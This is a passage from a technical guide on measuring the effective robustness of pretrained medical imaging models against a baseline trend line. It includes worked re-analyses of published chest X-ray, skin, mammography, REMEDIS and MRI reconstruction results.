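Suppose the baseline is a line fitted to 20 models on the probit scale. If their internal accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their external accuracies scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, the line's standard error at the mean internal accuracy is 0.022, or about 0.6 percentage points at an external accuracy of 80%. Three standard deviations above the mean, the standard error is 0.071, or about 2 percentage points at the same external accuracy.

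That formula assumes that the line stays straight, which the data cannot confirm beyond the best baseline model. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend on ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on these photographs. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A line fitted only to the weaker models would have been almost flat, and every stronger model would have appeared remarkably robust. An external medical test set of cases that an earlier model missed could produce the same bend.

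### Comparing models at the same internal accuracy

Models trained from scratch on a few thousand scans may never reach the internal accuracy of a pretrained model. Researchers can then fine-tune the pretrained model on less data to lower its internal accuracy, and compare the models' external accuracy where their internal accuracy matches.

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained each language model on subsets of different sizes, chose the training settings separately for each subset, and interpolated between the results to estimate external accuracy at any given internal accuracy. Models can then be compared at the same internal accuracy even if no two trained models match exactly.

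An invented medical example shows the calculation:

| Model | Training patients | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.800 |
| Pretrained | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.800 |
| Pretrained | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.830 |
| Pretrained | 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.870 |

Interpolating halfway between the two smaller pretrained runs gives an external AUC of 0.815 at an internal AUC of 0.88. Pretraining raised the external AUC by 0.07 with all 10,000 patients, but by only 0.015 at the same internal accuracy.

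Liu and colleagues' results show why one such comparison isn't enough. Pretraining on more text, from 10 million to a billion tokens (words or parts of words), always reduced the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given internal accuracy. At matched internal accuracy, it improved average external accuracy in sentiment analysis and in judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not in question answering. Results on individual test sets often differed from these averages. The tasks involved text, but the method applies directly to images.

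The matched comparison uses a model fine-tuned on perhaps 1,500 patients, which may behave differently from the model a hospital would install. Hwang and Cheung (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found that fine-tuning on small datasets can itself damage robustness. The damage was greatest in CLIP models with the largest pretraining datasets, and the supervised models they tested did not show this collapse. Fine-tuning a CLIP-type medical model on a small subset could therefore understate the robustness of the full model. Very small subsets also give erratic results, which Liu and colleagues suspect happened with a large language model fine-tuned on fewer than 1,000 examples.

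Using early checkpoints is another way to match internal accuracy, but it tends to produce the opposite error. If a pretrained model is most robust halfway through fine-tuning, as Andreassen and colleagues found, a checkpoint from that stage will overstate the finished model's robustness.

Two models can also have the same internal accuracy at different stages of training. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method that copies only a pretrained network's attention patterns, meaning which parts of an image it combines. The models trained with copied attention at first seemed less robust. But each run had been stopped when its internal accuracy levelled off, and runs that differed only in their random seed stopped as many as 145 epochs apart. When all three runs completed their planned training, the robustness gap fell below the preset threshold in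 two of them. A matched comparison should therefore use finished runs where possible and report how long each one trained.

### When models learned from different sources

Everything so far assumes that one internal test set is equally familiar to every model. When it isn't, Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use one internal test set for each training source. With accuracies x and y on two such sets, the baseline becomes

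logit(expected external accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b,

where w₁, w₂ and b come from an ordinary regression. Effective robustness is then the vertical distance from a plane.

Fitting a plane needs more varied models than fitting a line. If every baseline model with a high x also has a high y, the regression can't separate their effects. Shi and colleagues therefore also trained models on mixtures of the two sources. In their comparison of ImageNet with LAION, a collection of captioned web images, 56 of the 107 models were trained on such mixtures.

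The correction removed the average advantage of the LAION-trained CLIP models, but Shi and colleagues used those same models to fit the plane, which breaks the rule of fitting only to baseline models. A regression with an extra coefficient can absorb a real difference between groups.

Their results on models left out of the fit largely answer this concern. For publicly released CLIP models trained on a larger LAION collection, average ρ fell from 22.59 points when the baseline used ImageNet accuracy alone to 1.30 when it used both test sets. On ImageNet-R, however, the plane left 7.49 points unexplained.

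For a medical example, suppose hospital A supplies the fine-tuning data, hospital B supplied some of the pretraining data, and hospital C is the external site. Let w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.2.

| Model | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Accuracy at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only at A | 90% | 80% | 83.1% |
| Pretrained on scans that include B | 90% | 88% | 86.9% |

Both models lie on the plane, so their ρ is zero. If the baseline used only accuracy at A, the pretrained model's ρ would be +3.8 points. Patients at C benefit from those points either way, but the explanation changes because the advantage comes with better performance at B. Adding labelled scans from B to an ordinary training set might have produced the same gain.

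Applying this to a large foundation model is difficult. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) pretrained two networks on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 sources. Fitting a separate coefficient for each source would require a labelled test set from every source for the same task, and far more baseline models than anyone could train. A more realistic study could group the sources by country, scanner manufacturer or type of hospital, and hold out labelled patients from two or three of the largest groups.

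Shi and colleagues also assume that the internal test sets resemble one another more than they resemble the external data, which may not hold for hospitals. If C is much more like B than like A, accuracy at B is close to an external result, and controlling for it would remove the robustness the study is meant to measure.

The plane is no better than the line as a measure for models that were all trained on one source. Among the LAION-trained models, the two measures' rankings were negatively correlated on ImageNet-V2 (−0.49). Shi and colleagues recommend using both.

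### Putting an interval on the distance

The interval around ρ must account for several sources of random variation, and common methods account for only some of them. Miller and colleagues gave each accuracy an interval based on the number of test images, which leaves out uncertainty in the fitted line. Taori and colleagues refitted the line to 1,000 random samples of the baseline models, but this does not account for variation from the choice of test images.

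A fuller method is to draw patients at random with replacement from the internal and external test sets, rescore every model on them, refit the line and recalculate ρ. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the interval. Each draw should use the same patients for all models, as *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* does with images, because models tend to fail on the same cases. For two models with 80% accuracy on 500 patients, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points if their errors are uncorrelated and 1.6 points if they have a correlation of 0.6.

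Resampling should also include the baseline models, with each training run kept whole. Twenty checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights and order of images, so they provide much less information than 20 separate runs. A single run of the pretrained model can also be above the line by chance, even if the line is known perfectly. With the earlier scatter of 0.1 on the probit scale, 95% of ordinary models would fall within about 6 percentage points of the line at an external accuracy of 80%, so a single pretrained model 3 points above it would not be unusual.

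Noise in internal accuracy is more serious because it biases the result. Ordinary regression treats the horizontal axis as exact. If the true internal accuracies have variance V and measurement adds noise with variance E, the fitted slope is too shallow by a factor of

V / (V + E).

Suppose the true standard deviation of internal accuracy is 0.2 on the probit scale and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope is then multiplied by 0.8, so a true slope of 0.7 becomes 0.56. For a pretrained model whose internal accuracy is 0.5 above the baseline average, the prediction is too low by 0.07, which adds about 2 points to ρ at an external accuracy of 80%. Pretrained models usually have above-average internal accuracy, so this error tends to make them look robust when they aren't.

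Resampling patients doesn't remove the bias, because every refitted line is also too shallow. A wider range of baseline models reduces it. If their true standard deviation were 0.5, the same noise would add only about 0.4 points. A larger internal test set also helps, as does Deming regression, which fits a line while allowing for error on both axes. Deming regression requires the relative size of the two errors, which you can estimate by resampling patients. Only noise that differs between models causes this bias, since an unusually easy set of internal patients raises all the scores together.

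All of this concerns one external hospital, but showing that pretraining improves robustness at outside hospitals in general requires a sample of hospitals. Suppose the true ρ varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 4 points, and patient sampling adds a standard error of 2 points at each.

| External hospitals | Patients at each | 95% margin for the average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | As described | ±7.1 points |
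| 4 | Unlimited | ±6.4 points |
| 10 | As described | ±3.2 points |

Adding six hospitals to a study of four helps much more than adding any number of patients at the original four. Variation between hospitals can't be estimated from a single hospital. The study should fit a separate baseline line for each hospital and then average the ρ values, because the slope and the difficulty of the cases can differ between hospitals. Hospitals that share scanners, protocols or a parent organisation provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated hospitals.

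Few studies have such a sample. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) confirmed independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies (24.5%). Harsy and colleagues' evaluation is unusually broad, with 160,000 volumes and 108 datasets, but only seven of the datasets were chosen to introduce a distribution shift. The sample size for a general claim about such shifts is therefore closer to seven than to 160,000. Simple resampling also understates the uncertainty with so few datasets. With seven, a standard bootstrap interval for the average is about a quarter narrower than the usual small-sample interval, so an advantage should not count as established if its bootstrap interval barely excludes zero.

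## A worked example with chest X-ray and skin models pretrained at different scales

In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021), Mustafa, Loh and colleagues at Google asked whether pretraining on more everyday photographs produces better medical models. They compared three pretraining collections: ImageNet, with 1.3 million images; the fuller ImageNet-21k, with 14 million; and JFT, a private Google collection of 300 million web images with noisy labels. They published internal and external results for more than a dozen pretrained models, which is enough to try the method on real medical data.

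The networks came from the Big Transfer (BiT) family and had between 24 million and 380 million weights. The baseline was a standard ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, the usual choice in medical imaging. The smallest BiT network is the same size as the baseline but rescales the signals between its layers differently.

The researchers fine-tuned these networks for three tasks and then tested them on data from elsewhere without further training.

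| Task | Internal data | External data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, five findings | CheXpert, from Stanford | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Average AUC |
| Skin, 26 common conditions and "other" | Photographs from a teledermatology service | Skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand | Share of cases where the model's first choice is right |
| Mammography, cancer within 39 months | UK screening | A hospital in Chicago | AUC |

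The largest network, pretrained on JFT, outperformed the standard model on external data by 6.3 points for skin, 1.9 for chest X-rays and 1.5 for mammography (AUCs here are multiplied by 100). Its lead on internal data was smaller in each case, at 5.3, 1.2 and 1.2 points. Mustafa and colleagues conclude that pretraining at scale "guards against performance degradation due to distribution shift".

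The external gains are values of relative robustness (τ), and they reflect both the largest model's bigger network and its additional pretraining data. With the same network, switching the pretraining data from ImageNet to JFT gives an external gain of 0.9 points for skin, 1.3 for chest X-rays and 0.6 for mammography. So for skin, 5.4 of the 6.3 points came from the bigger network.

A positive τ is not enough to support the claim about distribution shift, and Mustafa and colleagues did not fit a baseline trend line. The lines below were calculated for this report from the two appendix tables in their paper. All their models were pretrained on ImageNet or a larger dataset, so the calculations can only test whether pretraining on a larger dataset adds effective robustness (ρ) beyond what ImageNet gives.

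These are the published averages for skin images and chest X-rays, each over ten training runs. The two numbers in a BiT network's name are its depth and width.

| Network | Pretraining | Skin, internal | Skin, external | Chest, internal | Chest, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 58.7 | 22.3 | 76.2 | 75.0 |
| BiT 50×1 | ImageNet | 59.3 | 23.6 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
| BiT 50×1 | ImageNet-21k | 61.9 | 25.7 | 76.8 | 74.7 |
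| BiT 50×1 | JFT | 61.9 | 26.0 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| BiT 101×1 | ImageNet | – | – | 76.4 | 75.1 |
| BiT 101×1 | ImageNet-21k | – | – | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| BiT 101×1 | JFT | – | – | 76.8 | 75.8 |
| BiT 50×3 | ImageNet | 62.1 | 26.1 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| BiT 50×3 | ImageNet-21k | 63.2 | 26.2 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
| BiT 50×3 | JFT | 63.7 | 27.2 | 77.4 | 75.7 |
| BiT 101×3 | ImageNet | 62.0 | 27.7 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| BiT 101×3 | ImageNet-21k | 64.0 | 26.8 | 77.2 | 76.4 |
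| BiT 101×3 | JFT | 64.0 | 28.6 | 77.4 | 76.9 |

### Skin models above one line and below another

The skin models lose more than half their accuracy at the outside clinics, and scale hardly changes the loss. Accuracy drops 36.4 points for the standard model and 35.4 for the largest. The 101×3 network pretrained on ImageNet has the smallest drop, 34.3 points.

Two baselines are possible, one fitted to all ten models and one fitted only to the four pretrained on ImageNet. The scores are untransformed.

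| Models in the fit | Slope | R² | ρ of the largest model | Average ρ of the six models with larger pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.91 | 0.81 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Four pretrained on ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.91 | −0.9 | −1.6 |

The baseline fitted to all ten models includes the models under test, which shift the line towards their own results. Against this baseline, the largest model looks slightly robust. The model furthest above the line, by 1.8 points, was pretrained on ImageNet.

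The second baseline follows the rule of fitting only to models without the pretraining under test, and it reverses the conclusion. All six models with larger pretraining fall below the line, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Using a probit scale for the axes makes little difference, putting the largest model 1.1 points below the line instead of 0.9.

Neither verdict deserves much confidence. The best ImageNet model has an internal accuracy of 62.1%, so the line must extend almost two percentage points beyond its data to reach the largest model. The line is also based on only four data points, which leaves its slope very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 2.6. The 95% margin for a new model at 64.0% internal accuracy is ±6.2 percentage points, more than twice the largest of these distances. The largest model's external accuracy is also uncertain, with a published interval from 27.6% to 29.5%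 that covers only the variation between training runs.

Four models can be compared without a fitted line because their internal accuracies all fall between 61.9% and 62.1%. The two pretrained on ImageNet reached 26.1% and 27.7% externally, while the two with larger-scale pretraining reached 25.7% and 26.0%. Larger-scale pretraining shows no advantage at matched internal accuracy, although here the models that had it were also smaller networks.

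Comparing pretraining datasets within one network avoids that problem. The table allows six such comparisons, two for each of the three BiT networks. In all six, the external gain was smaller than the internal gain. On average, a larger pretraining dataset added 2.0 points internally and just under 1.0 externally. With the 101×3 network, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k raised the internal result by 2.0 points but lowered the external result by 0.9.

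The disproportionate external gain came from the larger network instead. Replacing the standard model with the 101×3 network, both pretrained on ImageNet, raised accuracy by 3.3 points internally and 5.4 externally. The larger network may cope better with the new clinics, but accuracy is a poor measure of this when the mix of diseases changes so much. The most common conditions are eczema and psoriasis in the internal data and cancers in the external data, so a model can gain external accuracy just by suggesting cancer more often.

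### One chest X-ray model tilts the line

The chest X-ray results look better for the robustness claim. The drop shrinks from 1.2 AUC points for the standard model to 0.5 for the largest. However, the internal AUCs of all 13 models lie within 1.2 points of each other, which is a narrow range for estimating a slope.

The 50×1 BiT network pretrained on ImageNet has a large influence on the fits. Its internal AUC is 76.5, but its external AUC is only 72.8, almost two points below the next worst. The table shows the fits with and without this model. The scatter is the standard deviation of the fitted models around the line.

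| Models in the fit | Slope | R² | Scatter | ρ of the largest model | Average ρ of the eight models with larger pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0.78 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| All but the outlier | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Five pretrained on ImageNet | 1.52 | 0.19 | 1.25 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| The same five without the outlier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.07 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The largest model is above the line in every fit. In the first three fits, its distance from the line is at most 1.6 standard deviations, which is within the ordinary scatter. It is far outside the scatter in the last fit, where four ImageNet models lie almost exactly on a line and the 95% margin for a new model at the largest model's internal AUC is about ±0.5 points.

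That last fit is the strongest evidence for effective robustness in these tables, but it depends on removing an outlier after seeing its result. The outlier's external AUC is an average over ten runs, with an interval from 72.7 to 73.0, so one unlucky run doesn't explain it. A scatter of 0.07 is also unrealistically small, because the eight models with larger pretraining range from 0.8 below the same line to 0.8 above it, with four on each side and an average deviation of zero.

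The pretraining data can't be the whole reason for the largest model's position. The 50×3 network was also pretrained on JFT and has the same internal AUC of 77.4, but its external AUC is 1.2 points lower, at 75.7 compared with 76.9. The difference may be due to network depth, the particular pretraining run, or the fine-tuning settings.

The outlier supports the same conclusion. It has the same size and pretraining data as the standard model and a slightly higher internal AUC, but it does 2.2 points worse at the outside hospital. Small differences in network design seem to matter as much as a 200-fold increase in pretraining images.

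The largest model gains 1.9 points externally over the standard model, and we can split this into the part predicted by the internal gain and the part due to a change in ρ. On the line through all 13 models, an internal gain of 1.2 points predicts an external gain of 1.2 × 1.63, or about 2.0. This accounts for the whole gain, and ρ falls very slightly from the standard model's 0.7 points. If we fit the line without the outlier, it predicts a gain of 1.3 points, and ρ rises by the remaining 0.6. Whether the smaller drop reflects any robustness therefore depends on whether we include that one model in the fit.

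Mustafa and colleagues instead see a sign of underspecification, because the best and worst chest X-ray models differ by about 1 point internally but by over 4 points externally. Without the outlier, the external spread shrinks to 2.2 points. Some of this remaining spread is scatter around the line and some comes from the line's slope, and only the scatter suggests underspecification.

It is also unclear which findings the external average covers, because the paper's text doesn't specify them. The five CheXpert findings are atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), an enlarged heart, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), edema and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The text says that the two datasets have identical labels, but the appendix lists eight labels for the NIH data, and only three of them match: atelectasis, an enlarged heart and effusion. A later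 release of the NIH data labels consolidation and edema, so the researchers may have used that.

The choice matters because the findings differ so much in difficulty. A later paper from the same group gives separate CheXpert results for a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet pretraining. Its AUC was about 0.65 for atelectasis and for consolidation, but 0.82 to 0.86 for the other three. Its average AUC was 0.766 over all five findings and would have been 0.778 over just the three findings that match. This 1.2-point difference is as large as the standard model's drop, so the drop could be about twice its published size. A mismatch that shifts every model equally would leave ρ unchanged, but larger pretraining may not affect all the findings in the same way.

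### Mammography results from two sets of models

The mammography results can't support a baseline line. The original training data included US patients, so the US hospital could not serve as an external test site for those models. Mustafa and colleagues therefore retrained the models on UK data only for the external test, using the best settings from the original runs.

The retraining was right, but the internal and external tables now describe different models. The largest model's internal AUC of 87.1 comes from the version trained with US data, while its external AUC of 74.5 comes from the version trained without it. Placing a model on the scatter plot requires both results from the same version, and the paper doesn't give internal results for the retrained versions.

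Comparisons within the external table are still valid because every model there had the same training data. In the US, the standard model scored 73.0, the largest network scored 73.9 when pretrained on ImageNet, and the same network scored 74.5 when pretrained on JFT. The smallest BiT network pretrained on ImageNet scored 71.8, below the standard model, as it had on the NIH X-rays. These are differences in τ, and the table doesn't show how much of each came from higher internal accuracy.

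The same study contains most of an experiment that could answer the question. To measure how much pretraining reduces the need for labelled data, the researchers fine-tuned their networks on fractions of the training data. The largest network matched the standard model's internal performance with 62% of the data for mammography, 41% for chest X-rays and 30% for skin. Testing the networks trained on those fractions on the external data would have compared models at equal internal accuracy. Testing the ImageNet networks trained on smaller fractions would also have widened the baseline well beyond the 1.2 points available for chest X-rays.

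### Why external gains can exceed internal gains

The same group then studied self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels. The network learns to match two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops. In *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks this way first on ImageNet and then on unlabelled medical images. For skin cases with several photographs, they also trained the network to match different photographs of the same patient, which should make it less sensitive to viewpoint and lighting.

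"Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification" reports that, compared with supervised ImageNet pretraining, its best models raised internal accuracy from 63.4% to 70.0% for skin and internal AUC from 0.763 to 0.773 for chest X-rays. The paper also tests the models on NIH X-rays and on skin cases from clinics in Australia and New Zealand. It describes the improvement as "more pronounced" on the NIH X-rays than on CheXpert, and reports similar trends for skin. It takes this as evidence that self-supervised models generalise better.

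A larger gain outside than inside sounds like robustness, but a steep baseline line produces it too. Suppose that two models lie exactly on the line

external = a × internal + b.

Subtracting one model from the other gives

external gain = a × internal gain.

If a is greater than 1, any gain in internal accuracy comes with a larger gain in external accuracy, even though both models have a ρ of zero. The drop changes by (1 − a) × internal gain, so it shrinks. A larger external gain and a smaller drop are therefore the same observation, and neither distinguishes better robustness from better internal accuracy.

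Slopes above 1 are easy to get on the ordinary scale. If the baseline is a straight line through zero on the probit scale, with slope k, its slope on the ordinary scale at internal accuracy x is

k × φ(kz) / φ(z), where z = Φ⁻¹(x)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For k = 0.7, the value used earlier, the ordinary slope is 0.84 at an internal accuracy of 80%, 1.06 at 90% and 1.40 at 95%. A model near the ceiling has little room to improve internally, while its external score still has plenty. The same formula holds for the AUC.

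Noisier internal labels have a similar effect, because random label errors shrink all differences in AUC. If they shrink internal differences by a fifth, the external labels are clean, and one model's true gain over another is the same on both datasets, the measured external gain will be 1.25 times the internal one.

Azizi and colleagues show their external results only in a chart, without the numbers needed for a fit. But the earlier study used the same pair of chest X-ray sources, and its four possible baselines have slopes from 0.99 to 1.63. If there is no effective robustness, an internal gain of 1.0 AUC points predicts an external gain of 1.0 to 1.7 points. For skin, the two slopes of 0.91 and 1.30 predict an external gain of 6.1 to 8.7 points from an internal gain of 6.7. Internal accuracy alone could therefore explain a more pronounced external improvement, and settling the claim would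 require knowing the size of that improvement.

### REMEDIS on six tasks

*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022), the follow-up, gives more numbers and introduces REMEDIS, which combines the two earlier ideas. REMEDIS starts from a BiT network pretrained on JFT, continues with self-supervised learning on unlabelled medical images, and ends with fine-tuning on the labelled task. The 2022 preprint, which was followed by a journal version in 2023, compares REMEDIS on six tasks with networks that had only ImageNet or only JFT pretraining.

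The preprint's headline figures are relative improvements over ImageNet pretraining of up to 11.5% internally and up to 15.8% externally. Both maxima come from one task, finding cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The preprint doesn't state as a general result that external gains exceed internal ones, though readers might infer it from these figures.

The next table shows the ratio of external to internal gain for REMEDIS over ImageNet pretraining, calculated from the preprint's main results. The ratio is the slope a baseline would need for both models to lie on it. A ratio above 1 means the external gain was larger.

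| Task | Change from internal to external data | Internal gain | External gain | Ratio | Ratio on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US service to Australian clinics | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Diabetic macular edema | Thailand to Australia | 0.015 | 0.046 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Chest X-ray | CheXpert to NIH | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer to colorectal cancer | 0.098 | 0.119 | 1.2 | 0.74 |
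| Colorectal cancer survival | Same institute, later years | 0.034 | 0.063 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Mammography | UK to US | 0.018 | 0.025 | 1.4 | 0.90 |

(The skin score is the share of cases with a correct diagnosis among the model's first three choices. The others are AUCs.)

Four of the six external gains are larger than the corresponding internal gains on the ordinary scale, but only two are on the probit scale. The lymph node task shows the ceiling effect clearly. REMEDIS raised the internal AUC from 0.856 to 0.954 and the external AUC from 0.757 to 0.876, so the external gain was larger. In probit units, the internal gain was larger, at 0.62 compared with 0.46.

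Only the chest X-ray and skin tasks, the same two as in the 2021 study, showed a smaller external gain even on the ordinary scale. The two studies used the same labelled skin cases for training and internal testing, but they differed in pretraining, chest X-ray splits, external test samples and possibly the skin metric. The result suggests that self-supervised pretraining doesn't reliably produce the earlier pattern, though these differences mean it isn't a failed replication.

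The largest ratio, for diabetic macular edema (swelling at the centre of the retina), probably mixes results from two network sizes. The researchers tried both sizes and reported the best results. The test statistics in the preprint's appendix match the larger network for the internal comparison and the smaller one for the external comparison. When REMEDIS and ImageNet pretraining both used the larger network, their external AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.16).

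The survival task has a different weakness. Its external test set has only 168 patients, all from the institute that supplied the training data, though from later years. If a third of them died of the disease, each external AUC would have a standard error of about 0.045 from sampling alone, which is more than the 0.029 by which the external gain exceeds the internal one. The preprint's intervals are much narrower because they measure variation across repeated training runs on a fixed set of patients. The gains over the model pretrained on JFT were nearly equal, at 0.049 internally and 0.048 externally.

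A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out effective robustness either, because the true baseline may be flatter still. The preprint reports only two comparison models per task, and a line through two points is a weak baseline, but the lymph node results at least allow a rough calculation:

| Pretraining | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.757 |
| JFT | 0.916 | 0.791 |
| REMEDIS | 0.954 | 0.876 |

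On the probit scale, the line through the first two models has a slope of only 0.36. At an internal AUC of 0.954 it predicts an external AUC of 0.821, so REMEDIS has a ρ of about +0.055, the largest apparent effect in the three studies. A plausible cause is the self-supervised step, which used 50 million patches of tissue from 32 studies of different cancers. Training on so many kinds of tissue may well help a network transfer better from breast cancer patients to colorectal cancer patients.

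The internal scores are imprecise because the internal test set has only 129 cases. Each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03, which is half the difference between the internal AUCs of the two models that define the line. If the JFT model's true internal AUC were 0.886, the line would be about twice as steep, and ρ would be close to zero.

The same approach fails for the survival task, where the JFT model has a lower internal AUC than the ImageNet model (0.699 against 0.714) but a higher external one (0.664 against 0.649), so the line through them slopes downwards. For chest X-rays, the two comparison models differ by 0.002 internally, which is too little to define a slope.

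The mammography comparison needs no slope because REMEDIS and the JFT model have almost the same internal AUC in the preprint's main table, 0.870 and 0.869. Their external AUCs are 0.725 and 0.711, which suggests a ρ of about +0.014 relative to JFT pretraining. Patient sampling gives each external AUC a standard error of about 0.01, although part of that error cancels in the difference because both models were tested on the same patients. An appendix table, however, gives the JFT model's internal AUC as 0.855. If that figure is right, the internal AUCs no longer match, and REMEDIS gained 0.015 internally and 0.014 externally.

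Azizi and colleagues had the material for a better analysis. They plot each training run's internal result against its external result for REMEDIS and the JFT model, but draw no baseline. Repeated runs of one model cover too little of the internal range to establish one. Adding models fine-tuned on fewer patients would have covered enough of that range.

### Newer pretrained models and the slope

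Among the models tested in 2026, a baseline on which external accuracy rises with internal accuracy could explain why DINOv3 kept its lead on outside chest X-rays. On eye photographs from a French hospital, MedSigLIP did much better than RETFound, with an external AUC of 0.915 against 0.697, but the internal AUCs in that comparison ranged only from 0.980 to 0.985. Even if MedSigLIP had the highest internal AUC and RETFound the lowest, the baseline would need a slope of more than 7 on the probit scale to account for the external gap. No plausible baseline is that steep, so internal accuracy does not explain MedSigLIP's advantage, though its higher image resolution may have contributed.

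## Results for MRI reconstruction and organ segmentation

Models that produce an image or an outline need different scores from models that give a diagnosis. The usual score for a reconstructed MRI scan is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure with a reference image and equals 1 for a perfect match. The usual score for the outline of an organ or tumour is the Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and reference outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Neither score is a proportion of correct answers, so the theoretical argument for a straight line on the probit scale doesn't apply, and whether internal and external scores form a line has to be tested empirically.

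### One line for trained and untrained MRI methods

An MRI scanner takes time to measure the spatial frequencies of an image. Accelerated MRI records only some of these frequencies, and software reconstructs the image from them. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) tested four kinds of reconstruction from a quarter of the usual measurements in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*. They describe this as the first study of distribution shift in image reconstruction.

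Two of the methods, U-Net and VarNet, are neural networks trained on many pairs of incomplete measurements and finished images. The third, ConvDecoder, is a network with no training data, which starts afresh and fits itself to each scan. The fourth is a classical method that looks for the image x that minimises

‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁,

where y is the measurements, A converts an image into measurements, and H breaks the image into wavelets (small wave-like patterns). The second term favours images that need few wavelets. The last two methods learn nothing from other patients, but someone still has to choose settings such as λ, and Darestani and colleagues tuned these on the same data that they used to train the networks. With variants of each method, they had about 15 models to plot.

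| Shift | Training or tuning data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | fastMRI, a large public collection of knee scans in 3 mm slices | 18 knee scans from Stanford in 0.6 mm slices, which are noisier |
| New anatomy | Knees or brains | The other of the two |
| Hard images | fastMRI knees | The 100 of 995 fastMRI knee images that a fifth method reconstructed worst |

Every method did worse under every shift, by a similar amount, and external SSIM rose linearly with internal SSIM. The best method internally was typically also the best externally. Darestani and colleagues plot the fitted lines but do not state their slopes in the text. They describe the gap between the fitted line and the diagonal as constant for the hard images, which means a slope of about 1.

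With a slope of 1, the model with the smallest drop also has the highest effective robustness, so the usual objection to comparing drops may not apply to MRI reconstruction. But the slope depends on the data, so a study would have to fit its own line before comparing models by their drops.

The classical method surprisingly loses as much as the trained networks, even though only its settings can be wrong for the new data. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, measured the effect of these settings on two types of fastMRI knee image. Using the wrong λ lowered SSIM by 0.004 on one type (from 0.792 to 0.788) and by 0.007 on the other. If tuning matters as little for the Stanford knees, most of the classical method's loss there must come from the images being harder to reconstruct. The trained networks probably share that part of the loss, which no pretraining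 could remove.

In the anatomy results, the horizontal axis gives each model's score on brain images after training on brains, and the vertical axis gives its score on the same images after training on knees. The horizontal axis is therefore the score of a reference trained at the external site, not internal accuracy in the usual sense, and the difficulty of the images cancels out. When Darestani and colleagues plot the same models' knee scores against their brain scores, all of them do better on brains. The conventional drop from internal to external score would make a move from knees to brains look like an improvement, even though training on the wrong anatomy did harm.

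VarNet stays on the line for the Stanford knee data only because the researchers adjusted the resolution of the measurements for it. Without that adjustment, VarNet, the best method internally, was particularly sensitive to the shift. A hospital that installed it without knowing about the problem would have seen a much larger drop in performance than the plot shows.

SSIM can also fail to reflect errors that matter to a radiologist. U-Net and VarNet trained on knees left streaks and ghost structures in some brain images, while ConvDecoder was more stable. However, in 22 knee images with marked abnormalities, VarNet reproduced the abnormal regions most accurately and the classical method least accurately, the same order as for overall SSIM.

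None of these networks had pretraining, so the study supplies a baseline line and leaves open whether anything rises above it.

### Training on more varied scanners

Lin and Heckel looked for an intervention that produces effective robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it. They trained models on more varied scans. This isn't pretraining, because the models learned the final task directly from every scan, but it tests the idea that data covering the differences between scanners can move a model off the line.

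The researchers split fastMRI into groups by body part, image contrast and scanner, each with 2,048 training images. For each shift, they used one side for training and the other for the external test: knees versus brains, three types of brain contrast versus a fourth, and 1.5 tesla scanners versus 3 tesla scanners. The baseline models were trained on the single training group that transferred best to the external data. Since the researchers chose that group by its external result, the comparison favours the baseline. They trained U-Nets, VarNets and transformers, and widened the range of internal scores by stopping training early and by using a quarter of the images.

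The baseline models fell close to a line for all three shifts. Models trained on all the training groups together fell above it, and models whose training also included the external groups were higher still. The SSIM gains appear only in plots, but a smaller experiment on acceleration gives exact values. One U-Net was trained on knee scans with 2, 4, 8 and 16 times acceleration, and others were trained on one setting each. All of them then reconstructed scans with 3 times acceleration.

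| Training data | SSIM at 2× | SSIM at 4× | SSIM at 3× (external) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× only | 0.945 | – | 0.906 |
| 4× only | – | 0.903 | 0.899 |
| 2×, 4×, 8× and 16× | 0.944 | 0.902 | 0.912 |
| 3× only | – | – | 0.921 |

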